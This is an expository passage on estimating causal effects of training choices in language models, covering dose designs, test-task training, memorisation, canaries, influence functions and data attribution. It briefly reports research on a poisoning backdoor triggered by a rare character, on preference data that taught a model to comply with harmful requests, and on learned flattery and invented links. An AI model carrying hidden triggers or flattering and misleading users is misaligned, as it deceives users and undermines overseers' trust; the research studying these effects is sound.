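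A model with a dose of 0.1 would help a great deal, since the line predicts a change of 3.2 points and the curve predicts 0.7. de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues (2024), in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators When No Unit Remains Untreated*, build their main estimator on such "quasi-untreated" units, whose doses are close to zero. They use these units as the control group:

average effect per unit of dose = (average change − average change near dose zero) / average dose

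Units with larger doses count for more in this average. To estimate the change near zero dose, the method fits a line only to units whose doses fall below a cut-off, and takes the line's value at a dose of zero. Few units contribute, so the estimate is imprecise. The working-paper version, *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences in Heterogeneous Adoption Designs without Stayers* (2025), reports simulations in which the true effect was 1.67 per unit of dose. The standard error was 1.23 with 100 units and 0.54 with 500. Analysts would rarely have even 100 comparable families of language models.

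The working paper also shows why a good linear fit can mislead. If the curve in the example is right, the effects per unit of dose are 5, 3.5 and 2.75, yet a regression on dose gives 2, which is below all three. Regression compares models with high doses to models with low doses, so it subtracts the effect on the low-dose models. Here the weights on the three effects are −0.29, −0.14 and 1.43. A linear relationship shows that the effect per unit is constant only if some doses are close to zero.

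The effect of training on language models may well rise steeply at first and then level off. In Bhatia and colleagues' WildChat experiment, for example, neutral answers on immigration neared their peak early in fine-tuning. A straight line fitted to larger doses would mistake most of such an effect for background trend. A developer that used 500 examples when others used 50,000 may also be a poor stand-in for one that used none, because 500 examples may be enough to produce much of the effect.

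### Bounds when every dose is large

Without doses near zero, an analyst can still assume a limit on the effect per unit of dose. In the example, suppose each batch adds between 0 and 5 points on average. The model with dose 1 rose by 5 points, so the trend lies between 0 and 5, and the effect at dose 4 lies between 6 and 11. The bounds are narrower when the smallest dose is a small fraction of the average dose.

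de Chaisemartin and colleagues apply this to a study of NTV, a Russian television channel that began in 1996 and was then the only one outside government control. The share of people who could receive it ranged from 28 to 91 percent across 1,938 subregions. The original regression implied that raising this share from zero to 100 percent would add 6.65 percentage points to the vote for an opposition party, the SPS. Even if no effect could exceed 13 points in either direction, the bounds ran from −2.88 to 9.99, so the data did not establish that the channel helped the party at all.

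The paper's other application had small doses but violated the parallel trends assumption. When China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, 103 American industries lost between 2 and 64 percentage points of potential tariff protection. Employment in the more exposed industries had already been falling relative to the others before 2001. Allowing each industry its own linear trend shrank the estimated effect on log employment in 2004 from −0.54 to −0.31. Doses near zero would not have fixed the problem of differing trends.

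The starting point may also be a problem for assistants. The design works if all base models received the same small dose of assistant text in pretraining, but the effect is then measured relative to that dose. If the dose varied between base models, the analyst would need controls whose exposure stayed constant. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020) warns that such controls may not exist when groups are partly treated at the start.

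### Comparing public models

Researchers who study public models usually lack some of what these designs require. In what König and colleagues call the observational approach, each training run is one row in a dataset. A regression relates parts of the training recipe, such as model size and amount of data, to an outcome, typically a benchmark score. Researchers have used such datasets to derive scaling laws, which predict performance from size and data, and to choose pretraining data.

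The first difficulty is that few runs are fully documented. A pretraining mixture can have thousands of components, far more than there are runs with complete records, so analysts leave out most of the recipe and assume a simple relationship for the rest. König and colleagues mention two examples. Ruan and colleagues assume that scores follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, and Thrush and colleagues use only rank correlations between pairs of variables.

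Developers also withhold much of the information an analyst would want. They routinely keep proprietary models' parameter counts secret and often do not disclose the pretraining mixture of models whose weights they publish. Some researchers use a model's prediction error on each kind of text as a substitute for the share of that text in its training data. But a model could have a low error on legal documents because it trained on many of them or because it is larger.

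Pooling model families provides more data but may combine effects that differ. An average gain of 10 points could come from a gain of 25 in one family and a loss of 5 in another. König and colleagues cite evidence that scaling-law coefficients change with the pretraining data, and that conclusions about which data work best can reverse when other training settings change. An analyst could estimate a separate effect for each family but would need many runs in each.

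Models released at different times also differ in ways unrelated to the training. Difference-in-differences removes changes that affected all models equally, but it requires subtracting an earlier version of each model, which a table of unrelated models doesn't include. Controlling for release date helps only if some models from the same period got the training and others didn't. If nearly every developer adopted the training within a few months, its effect can't be separated from the effects of everything else that changed in those months.

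### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, dealt with such a jump by giving every model more of the treatment. The treatment was "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of a benchmark's task during training, for example by adding multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data. This can be done without access to the benchmark's own questions. The practice became common around late 2023, and nobody outside the developers knows how much each model received.

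The sample consisted of 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, the most recent from June 2024. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens, and compared models from before and after November 2023 on two benchmarks: MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They fitted this equation:

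accuracy = chance level + a × max(0, log compute − c) + θ × newer

Here c is the point at which models begin to do better than chance, "newer" is 1 for models from after the cut-off, and θ is the gap between newer and older models with the same compute. Newer models scored 7.3 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The gap shrank to about half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant. Older models improved far more than newer ones, as we would expect if newer models had already received most of this training. The result held for cut-offs in September 2023 and January 2024, and when the researchers tuned the learning rate in favour of newer models.

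To check the method, the researchers created the confounding themselves by fine-tuning a copy of each sufficiently large older model on the task data. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than newer models had. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the gaps shrank to 0.6 points.

An analyst could also easily credit the wrong cause in this sample. Models trained on both English and Chinese text scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K than models trained mainly on English with the same compute. After the adjustment, the difference was about 1 point and not significant, but an analyst running a regression on the unadjusted scores could attribute the gap to bilingual data. Similarly, the Qwen 1.5 models, whose developer included instruction data in pretraining, looked better than Llama 2 and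 Pythia until all three had the same fine-tuning.

The fine-tuning amounts to a dose experiment, and it changed the evidence on emergence, the sudden appearance of an ability once models reach a certain scale. Before any extra task data, older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining compute. This threshold fell to 5.6 × 10²¹ after fine-tuning on 6,400 examples and to 5.6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000. Smaller models apparently had some of the relevant ability but could not show it in this format without fine-tuning. The extra dose starts at exactly zero, but the models' total exposure to task data is unknown.

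### Equal treatment and no treatment

The adjustment equalizes treatment across models without removing it, so it estimates how far newer and older models would differ if all had extensive practice at the task. This is a controlled direct effect of release date. The estimate requires that practice saturates, so that models with different histories end up at the same effective level of practice. It does not directly show how newer models would have scored without practice.

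An invented example shows the gap between those questions:

| Models | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 40 | 52 |
| Newer | 50 | 52 |

If practice is the only relevant difference, the newer models would have scored 40 without it, and practice explains the whole 10-point gap. But better pretraining data might add 6 points to the scores of models that have never practised and nothing to the scores of models that have. The newer models would then have scored 46 without practice, and practice would explain only 4 points of the gap. Both accounts predict the same four scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rule out the second account by assuming that the effects of release date and practice are additive.

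The researchers have some independent support for this on MMLU. When they scored models by which answer text each model gave the highest probability, without listing the options, newer models led older ones by only 0.8 points even before fine-tuning. This test gives little advantage to models that have practised multiple choice, so it comes closer to removing the treatment. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had almost no advantage in the original format but led by 12.0 and 11.4 points once the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice.

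Results on five harder benchmarks are less clear. Fine-tuning on the same data nearly eliminated the gap on two, GPQA and MuSR. The gap fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems, and both remaining gaps were significant. The fine-tuning questions mostly had four options, so they may have been poor practice for MMLU-Pro, which has ten. With MMLU-Pro cut to four options, the remaining gap was 1.6 points and not significant. Newer models may also be better in ways that this fine-tuning doesn't teach.

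König and colleagues call the strategy powerful but object that it changes the research question from how pretraining affects capability to how well a model adapts to the test task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider adapted performance more useful, since people usually adapt base models before deploying them. That is a good reason for someone choosing a model to fine-tune, but a developer that wants to know how instruction data in pretraining affected its own model still needs the score that model would have had without the data.

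The same adjustment would be harder to interpret for hedging. A researcher could fine-tune two assistants on the same large set of hedged answers to test whether one hedges more because it had more hedging training. If both then hedged in nearly every answer, their rates would be equal whatever had caused the original difference. The benchmark scores did not have this problem, because models with more compute still scored higher after fine-tuning.

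## Can a single training run supply its own controls?

A developer that trains a model only once has no untreated model for comparison, but if the treatment is the inclusion of a single item, the items left out can serve as controls. For example, the model trains on some documents and not others, and its vocabulary includes some words as single units and splits the rest. Researchers can also insert test items at random and leave similar items out.

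These designs estimate only how training on an item changed the model's behaviour towards that same item. The estimates apply to the actual model at its full size, and usually don't require training a second one.

### Measuring memorisation with many models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the effect of a document on itself as a difference between two averages:

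memorisation of x = average accuracy on x of models trained with x − average accuracy on x of models trained without x

Accuracy is the share of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that the model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. For each of three datasets, the researchers trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters. They trained each model on a random quarter of roughly 2.1 million documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and 300 did not. They could therefore use the same 400 models to make an estimate for every document.

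An old press announcement written in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. Two near-identical articles about stock options scored below 0.04, because models that had not seen one of them could predict it from the many similar articles.

The estimates come close to the ideal experiment, but they measure the average behaviour of an architecture rather than the behaviour of one particular model. No developer could train a frontier model 400 times to get such estimates.

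### Measuring memorisation in one run

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, replaced the untreated models with documents held out of a single run. Their outcome is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a document, which is closer to zero when the model predicts the document better. The method takes a group of documents that the model trained on at step g and a group that it never trained on. It scores both groups with the checkpoint from just before step g and again with a later checkpoint c:

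effect = [trained documents at c − trained documents before g] − [held-out documents at c − held-out documents before g]

In this invented case, the scores are average log-likelihoods per token:

| Documents | Before step g | At checkpoint c | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on at step g | −3.0 | −2.4 | +0.6 |
| Held out | −3.1 | −2.7 | +0.4 |

The model improved on the held-out documents by 0.4 because it was learning the language in general. Training on these particular documents accounts for the remaining 0.2, which multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 1.2. Comparing only the later scores would give 0.3, which includes a 0.1 gap that existed before the model saw either group.

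This is difference-in-differences with documents in place of developers. It assumes parallel trends between the two groups, and that training on a document has no effect before it happens. Both assumptions are easier to defend here than in comparisons between companies, because developers normally shuffle their training data. A constant gap between the groups does not bias the estimate, so the method still works if a developer removed duplicates from the training data but not from the held-out set.

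Subtracting the earlier scores can also make the estimate more precise, because some documents are much harder to predict than others and subtraction largely removes those differences. If the scores before and after have a correlation of 0.9 across documents, the variance of the change is a fifth of the variance of a single score.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia, a set of eight open models with public checkpoints and 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They scored about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones at 96 points in the first pass through the data. The immediate effect of training on a sequence was larger early in the run, when the learning rate (the size of each update) was high. Much of this effect then faded, and what remained levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model saw the sequence. The smallest model retained no detectable memory.

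By the end of the pass, the models remembered the most recent sequences best, and the effect of many earlier ones was no longer statistically significant. A developer can therefore reduce memorisation of sensitive documents by putting them early in the run. Larger models memorised more and for longer, but the patterns were similar enough across sizes that the 410-million-parameter model's could be used to predict the 12-billion-parameter model's.

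Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so even the "immediate" effect includes some forgetting. A non-significant effect may be small rather than zero, especially since each group contained only about 100 sequences. Biderman and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same models found that a document's position made no difference to memorisation. Lesci and colleagues suspect the analyses disagree because they used different measures and statistical methods.

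### A cutoff in the vocabulary

Sometimes the items left out of a training run differ systematically from those included. Before a model reads text, a tokeniser divides it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary contains "hello", the model reads it as one token, and otherwise perhaps as "he" and "llo". *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much giving a string its own token raises the probability the model assigns to those characters. Comparing all strings inside the vocabulary with all those outside would not isolate this effect, because tokenisers favour common strings, which models predict better anyway.

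The solution relies on how developers build vocabularies. Byte-pair encoding, a common method, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens into a new one. The merge order ranks the candidate tokens, and the developer stops at an arbitrary vocabulary size, such as 32,000. Researchers can run the procedure past that point to see which strings would have come next. Candidates 31,990 and 32,010 are about equally common, but only the first has its own token.

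A comparison of this kind is called a regression discontinuity design. The analyst fits a curve to the outcomes on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap where they meet it:

effect at the cutoff = average log-probability just inside − average log-probability just outside

Positivity fails completely here because every rank is either always treated or never treated. The design instead assumes that average log-probability would change smoothly with rank if the cutoff had no effect. If the treated curve reached the cutoff at −9 and the untreated curve at −10, the effect would be 1, meaning the probability is about 2.7 times as high with treatment.

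That is roughly what Lesci and colleagues found in models with 850 million parameters. In models with fewer than 100 million, the effect reached 2.88 with byte-pair encoding, which means about 17 times the probability, and 2.51 with a related method called WordPiece. The effect also grew during training. They prove that a perfect model would show no effect, because it would give a string the same probability however the tokeniser split it.

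These numbers describe strings near the cutoff. Removing the token for a very common word such as "the", which is far from the cutoff, might have a much larger or smaller effect. The difference between the model sizes is also a reason not to assume a 2.7-fold effect in a frontier model.

### Ten experiments in one run

Researchers who control a training run can create treated and untreated items themselves. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) put ten experiments into a single run. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, 1.8 percent of which they had modified. They did the same with models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters.

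Bordt and Pawelczyk ran an experiment with canaries, which are artificial strings planted in training data to test whether a model memorises them. They randomly divided a set of conversations into 29 conditions of 4,000 each and kept another 34,907 out of the training data. The conditions varied the type of canary at the end of the conversation, its length, and whether the conversation appeared 1, 4 or 16 times. In another experiment, researchers added random noise to the model's internal representation of a random subset of the training text, and a statistical test could later detect which noise the model had encountered.

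To test the effect of leaked test questions, Bordt and Pawelczyk left out 10,000 benchmark questions and inserted others 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. Four repetitions raised accuracy on the leaked questions by about 1 percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19 points. In a related test, they inserted questions only early in the run and measured the remaining effect at the end. It was still significant for the smallest and largest numbers of repetitions but not for those in between. They suspect that the groups of questions differed systematically, which would mean the groups were not exchangeable.

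Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies that had each used separate training runs or fine-tuning, and all five reproduced the main findings:

- The effect of leaked test questions grows with repetition and fades with further training.
- Canaries made of rare tokens are the easiest to detect.
- A small amount of poisoned data can teach a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger.
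- A model's predictions of a batch of text improve sharply after training on it, then lose most of the gain.
- Models can complete texts word for word without having seen them in exactly that form.

A common test counts a text as memorised if the model can complete it exactly from its opening words. Lesci and colleagues point out that this assumes the model could not have done so without training on the text. Bordt and Pawelczyk chose 1,000 sequences that the original OLMo-2-1B could complete, all of which would count as memorised under this test. They removed every exact copy from the data and trained a new model, which still completed 74.4 percent of them. Many were software licences and other standard text, so near-copies probably remained in the data.

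At least one of the ten experiments needed a second model as its control. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09 percent of the training data with synthetic mathematics problems and compared the resulting model with the original OLMo-2-1B. Accuracy on new problems rose from 39.2 to 99.6 percent for those with one step and from 4.8 to 9.1 percent for those with ten. The comparison required both models to have the same architecture, initial weights and data order, which was possible because the original developers had published everything needed to match them. A frontier developer with only one run would have no untreated model for comparison, although one such model could serve many experiments at once. Two of the ten experiments have no reported results.

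### Checking for interactions between experiments

One run can replace ten only if the experiments don't interfere with each other in any combination. Testing every combination would require over a thousand full training runs, so Bordt and Pawelczyk used an approximation that requires less compute.

They took a checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B and trained it for 100 more steps, with data from one experiment making up about 1 percent of the tokens. They measured the outcomes of all the experiments, not just the one whose data they had added. They repeated this for each experiment, and once with data from all the experiments together. To judge whether a change was larger than normal fluctuation, they recorded how much each outcome varied over 2,000 steps of ordinary training.

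The procedure can detect interactions. On standard benchmarks, it showed that training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. It detected no significant effect of one experiment on another. Tests with a later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters gave similar results.

The test lasts only 100 steps, so it might miss an interaction that takes 100,000 steps to build up in the full run. It also could not cover the experiment on removed sequences, because the checkpoint had already seen them many times and leaving them out for 100 steps would change little. On benchmark questions that no experiment had touched, the full original model scored 55.51 percent and the full modified model 55.15 percent. This makes a large disruption unlikely, but two experiments could still interact without changing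 the average score.

### A control from probability theory

Random assignment can also provide a control that researchers calculate rather than measure. König and colleagues describe a privacy audit by Steinke and colleagues that randomly assigns each canary to either the training data or a held-out set. An auditor examines the finished model and guesses which canaries it trained on. If the model has learned nothing about the canaries, each guess has a 50% chance of being correct.

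With 1,000 canaries, such an auditor would guess 500 correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A score of 600 would be more than six standard deviations above that and hard to explain by luck. The audit doesn't need an untreated model, because the binomial distribution describes how the auditor would score if the model had no memory of the canaries.

Interference between canaries cannot cause a false alarm in this test, because canaries that have no effect on the model also have no effect on each other. Interference can distort estimates of how strongly the model memorises a typical canary, because the model might learn one canary more easily after seeing hundreds of similar ones. Adding canaries makes the audit more sensitive but also changes the model more. König and colleagues report accuracy losses from inserted canaries that range from negligible to 5 percent.

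### Influence functions

Influence functions calculate a control for an individual document without any held-out documents or random assignment. They estimate what the model's parameters would have been if its developer had left the document out:

parameters without x ≈ θ + (1/N) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(θ, x)

θ is the trained parameters and N is the number of training documents. The gradient ∇L(θ, x) shows how the model's loss (its prediction error) on document x changes as the parameters change. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average loss over all documents curves around θ. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H converts it into a shift in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat, because moving that way barely raises the loss on the other documents. The analyst scores document x with the original and shifted parameters and takes the difference as the effect.

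Training gives each document a weight of 1/N, and removing a document reduces its weight to zero. The formula calculates how the best parameters would move if the weight fell slightly, then assumes they keep moving at the same rate until the weight reaches zero.

An average of numbers is a simple case where we can check the answer. Suppose a model has one parameter, the loss is half the squared distance from each data point, and the data are fifty points at 15 and fifty at −5. The best parameter is the mean, 5. For a point at 15 the gradient is 5 − 15 = −10, and the Hessian is 1:

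Formula, one point removed: 5 + (1/100) × (−10) = 4.9

Exact answer: (500 − 15) / 99 = 4.899

The approximation is almost exact when we remove one point. If we remove all fifty points at 15, summing their individual influences gives an estimated mean of 5 − 50 × 0.1 = 0, but the true mean of the remaining points is −5. The estimate captures only half of the change because each influence is calculated with the other 49 points still in place.

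A developer who wants to know what a whole dataset did faces the same difficulty. If 5,000 hedging examples resemble each other, removing any one changes very little, as with the stock-options articles. The developer needs to know the effect of removing all 5,000, which may be far larger than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

Even for a single document, the formula is reliable only if the loss has one bowl-shaped minimum and training has reached it. Lesci and colleagues write that language models typically satisfy none of the necessary conditions, and that the resulting bias can be strong. König and colleagues (2026) also argue that the assumptions fail for frontier models, though they consider influence functions accurate for simple models such as linear and logistic regression, where the predictions match actual retraining. They don't give a figure for the error.

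Bordt and Pawelczyk cite several newer attribution methods that researchers have applied to large models without retraining, but running a method on a large model doesn't show that its predictions are correct. Until someone compares those predictions with results from models retrained without the documents in question, the methods are best used to choose which documents to investigate.

### Interference through shared weights

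Random assignment makes the treated and untreated items alike, but it does not stop them from interfering with each other through the weights they share. König and colleagues note that researchers have discussed this interference much less than exchangeability.

In the memorisation example, interference is part of the design. The held-out documents improved by 0.4 because the model trained on other documents, and the method subtracts that general learning. The same subtraction is a problem when the developer wants to measure general learning.

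Suppose a developer randomly selects half of 10,000 medical prompts, rewards hedging on those, and never trains on the rest. These figures are invented:

| Prompts | Hedging before | Hedging after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded | 5% | 30% | +25 |
| Held out | 5% | 28% | +23 |

Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 2 points. If nothing else changed during training, the reward raised hedging by 25 points on the prompts it covered and by 23 on those it didn't. The 2 points are a valid estimate of the extra hedging from rewarding a prompt directly, but they leave out almost all of the reward's effect. If the reward had generalised perfectly, the estimate would be zero.

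Interference can also make an effect look too large. If learning one set of invented facts made a model forget another set used as controls, performance on the controls would get worse and the gap between the two sets would widen. The developer could assign whole topics to treatment instead of single prompts, so that similar prompts receive the same training. That would reduce leakage between them, but it would leave fewer units to compare, and every topic would still share the same weights.

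### Which interventions suit the design

Bordt and Pawelczyk recommend combining experiments when small changes to the data have strong effects on specific outcomes. They advise caution when an experiment changes a large share of the data or when two experiments target similar behaviour. The same considerations help to decide whether an intervention leaves usable controls within a run:

| Intervention | Possible controls | Suitability |
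|---|---|---|
| Training on a particular document | Similar documents held out | Good for memorisation of that document |
| Adding invented facts | Other invented facts left out at random | Good if the facts are unrelated |
| Leaking test questions | Questions left out at random | Good for the leaked questions, poor for the benchmark as a whole |
| Teaching a response to a rare trigger | Prompts without the trigger | Good if the response stays tied to the trigger |
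| Rewarding hedging in all answers | None that the reward leaves unaffected | Poor |
| Changing the architecture or learning rate | None | Impossible |

The trigger case suggests a way to study broader behaviour. In the poisoning experiment, the model learned to repeat the user's prompt when the prompt contained a particular rare character ten times in a row. Without the trigger, it behaved much like the original OLMo-2-1B. A developer could similarly reward hedging only on prompts with a marker, assign the marker at random, and compare hedging with and without it. Prompts without the marker would be valid controls as long as the effect of the reward did not spread to them. But this would measure the effect of rewarding hedging on cue, which may differ from the effect of rewarding it everywhere.

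## Can the untreated model be rebuilt?

A developer that has no untreated model can try to make one by repeating the training without the intervention, at full size or on a smaller model. It can also start from the finished model and calculate how that model would have behaved without the intervention. Retraining comes closest to the ideal experiment but takes the most compute. Calculation takes little, but relies on assumptions that are hard to check without a retrained model.

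### What a repeated run has to keep the same

Suppose a developer wants to know what a hedging reward did to its assistant. It can return to the checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning and run that stage again without the reward. The rest of the recipe should match the original run, including the prompts, the learning rate, the number of steps and every later stage of training. Because software and hardware change between runs, the developer should also rerun the original recipe and use that model for the comparison instead of the released one.

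A developer who retrains the model without the reward should keep the rest of the recipe fixed but let the new model generate its own answers. Reinforcement learning trains a model on the answers it generates, so removing the reward also changes the training data, and that change is part of the reward's effect. If the new run reused the original model's answers, the new model would train on hedged text and the comparison would probably understate the effect.

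If the intervention is a dataset, the developer also has to decide whether to train on less data or replace the removed examples with others. If it trains on less data, it could train a third model with the same number of examples removed at random to see how much of the change comes from having less data.

Finally, two runs of the same recipe can produce different models, because random seeds determine such things as the order of the data. If s is the standard deviation of the outcome between such runs, and the developer trains n₁ treated and n₀ untreated models, then:

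standard error of the effect = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

With one model of each kind, nobody can estimate s, and testing the two models on more prompts does not help.

### Removing preference data from OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, retrained OLMo 2 7B, from the open OLMo project. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of a set of harmful requests that came with harmless formatting instructions. After direct preference optimisation (DPO) on 378,341 pairs of answers, it complied with 7.63 percent of the requests, although nobody had intended to teach it this.

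To find the pairs responsible, the researchers collected 150 prompts to which the model responded harmfully after DPO but not before. They averaged the difference in the fine-tuned model's activations between the two responses to get a direction, or probe, for the behaviour. They then calculated the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers in every training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with the probe. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

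They then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their preferred and rejected answers, and repeated DPO from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. For comparison, they also ranked pairs with a gradient-based method related to influence functions and with a language model that judged toxicity. The table gives the percentage of responses that were harmful, from 100 responses to each of 120 prompts.

| Change to the preference data | 3,000 pairs | 12,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
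|---|---|---|---|
| Remove at random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
| Remove by probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| Remove by gradient method | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 |
| Remove by toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |
| Swap at random | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Swap by probe | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

Removing 30,000 training pairs selected by a probe cut harmful compliance by 63 percent, from 7.63 percent to 2.86 percent. The 7.63 percent figure is a suitable baseline because it comes from a model retrained on the unmodified data, according to *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the study from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Aranguri works. The removal also shrank the dataset by 8 percent, but removing the same number of pairs at random left compliance at 6.67 percent. Compared with that control, removing the probe-selected pairs reduced compliance by 57 percent.

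The random removals also give a rough idea of how much results vary between training runs. If removing random pairs has no systematic effect, those three models and the baseline are roughly four runs of the same recipe. Their rates have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 1 point. The 4.8-point drop is far too large for this variation to explain. The 0.75-point gap between the probe and the toxicity judge at 30,000 pairs could easily be chance, although Xiao and Aranguri conclude that the probe works better. Their confidence intervals, half a point or less on either side, come from resampling prompts and leave out variation between training runs. Three runs per condition would reduce the standard error of the difference to about 0.6 points.

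Swapping answers replaces the original lesson with its opposite, so the resulting model is not an untreated one. Part of the 78 percent reduction in compliance from swapping 30,000 pairs may also come from the disruption itself, because swapping random pairs reduced compliance by 35 percent. Accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 72.5 to about 68 percent whether the researchers chose the swapped pairs by probe or at random, but it was 72.9 percent after removal by probe.

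The 4.8 points are the effect of these 30,000 pairs, which the researchers chose because they expected them to matter. DPO as a whole had a larger effect, raising compliance from near zero to 7.63 percent. Some of the behaviour remained after the removal, so either the other pairs also taught it or the ranking missed some of the pairs responsible. Removing more data may not always help. With the gradient method, compliance rose from 3.10 to 5.78 percent when 18,000 more pairs were removed. Those pairs may have included some that taught the model to refuse, although variation between runs could account for part of the rise.

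### Following contamination through post-training

A developer that rebuilds an untreated model also has to put it through every later stage of training. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, show how misleading the comparison can be if it stops too early. They took base models from Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (1 and 4 billion) and continued pretraining two copies of each on 25 billion tokens. One copy was trained only on clean data, while the other's first 2 billion tokens also included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and from MBPP, a programming benchmark.

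The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test questions appeared in training, then fell back. By the end of the 25 billion tokens, the gap between contaminated and clean models was close to zero. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on the benchmarks' official training questions, which did not include the test questions. They used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question.

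The gap returned after post-training. It exceeded 2 percentage points in every reported case except the smallest Qwen model after fine-tuning on GSM8K, and it reached 4 points in one case. A developer who had compared the models only before post-training would have concluded that the leaked questions no longer mattered.

Fine-tuning widened the gap only on the leaked benchmarks, but GRPO also widened it on GSMPlus and HumanEval, similar benchmarks whose questions the researchers had not leaked. The models may therefore have learned something useful from the leaked questions about mathematics and programming, or at least about the prompt format, which was the same in the leaked copies and the evaluation.

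The design holds almost everything else fixed, but the starting models may not be untreated. Kocyigit and Yildirim call them clean but did not control their original pretraining. Any earlier exposure was the same in both arms, so the comparison estimates the effect of five additional copies. The continued pretraining also stands in for a full run, in which the contamination could appear at any point. The error bars cover uncertainty from finite test sets but not variation between training runs, which matters when the gaps are only 2 to 4 points.

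### Traits planted in 5 percent of the data

Retraining is expensive, so developers would like to change a training run to cancel the effect of unwanted examples without finding and removing each one. To test such a change, they need a case where the untreated behaviour is known. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) created one in *Anatomy of Post-Training* by planting traits in the post-training data of Llama-3.1-8B.

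The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and a habit of mentioning goblins. For each trait, the researchers rewrote the answers to 5 percent of the fine-tuning prompts so that they showed the trait. For 5 percent of the DPO prompts, they also wrote new answer pairs in which the preferred answer had the trait and the rejected one was neutral. These changes were enough to teach the model all five traits. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the research, reports that the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, in unrelated contexts.

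The researchers tried four remedies during training:

- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction that asks for the trait. The model can then attribute the trait to the instruction, which is absent when people use the model.
- **Activation steering** pushes the model's activations towards the trait during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it.
- **Token filtering** leaves out the individual tokens that express the trait.
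- **Reward shaping** subtracts a score for the trait from the reward, so that displaying it earns nothing extra.

All four reduced the traits, though by different amounts. Token filtering worked less well on diffuse traits such as overconfidence, which no particular word expresses. Bhalla and colleagues did not test removing whole examples, because they knew which ones they had planted, and removing those would reproduce a standard training run. With a real intervention, a developer rarely has a complete list of the examples to remove.

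They also tested the remedies on habits that the model picked up from the original DPO data, such as heavy use of bold text, tables and emoji. They measured success by how far each habit returned to its level before DPO:

recovery = (rate after DPO − rate with remedy) / (rate after DPO − rate before DPO)

In a hypothetical case, a model uses bold text in 20 percent of answers before DPO, 60 percent after it and 30 percent after a remedy is applied. The remedy removes 30 of the 40 points that DPO added, so recovery is 75 percent. Full recovery would return the model to 20 percent, but that isn't necessarily the untreated rate. DPO on data with no preference for bold text might still have raised the rate to 25 percent, perhaps by making answers longer. In that case, full recovery would overshoot the untreated rate by 5 points.

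Most remedies also changed behaviors they did not target. Discouraging bold text, for example, tended to reduce other kinds of formatting. Because the resulting model differs from the original in more than its use of bold text, a developer could not use it to estimate how the preference for bold text affected anything else.

Rarer habits were harder to remove. DPO had taught the model to flatter users who asked dubious physics questions, write a peculiar kind of fan fiction, recognise benchmark questions and add mostly invented links to answers on sensitive topics. The best remedies reduced all four habits on average, but only the reduction in links was statistically reliable. Filtering the fan fiction examples out of the DPO data did not stop DPO from increasing the behaviour. The researchers found a much larger cluster of such stories in the fine-tuning data and suspect that DPO on related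 examples amplified what the model had learned there. To rebuild a model that never received an intervention, a developer may therefore have to remove the relevant data from several training stages.

### Using smaller models

Few developers would repeat a frontier training run to answer one question. A developer can instead train small models with and without the intervention and assume that the effect carries over to the large model, or that it changes predictably with size. König and colleagues' "proxy models" are an example.

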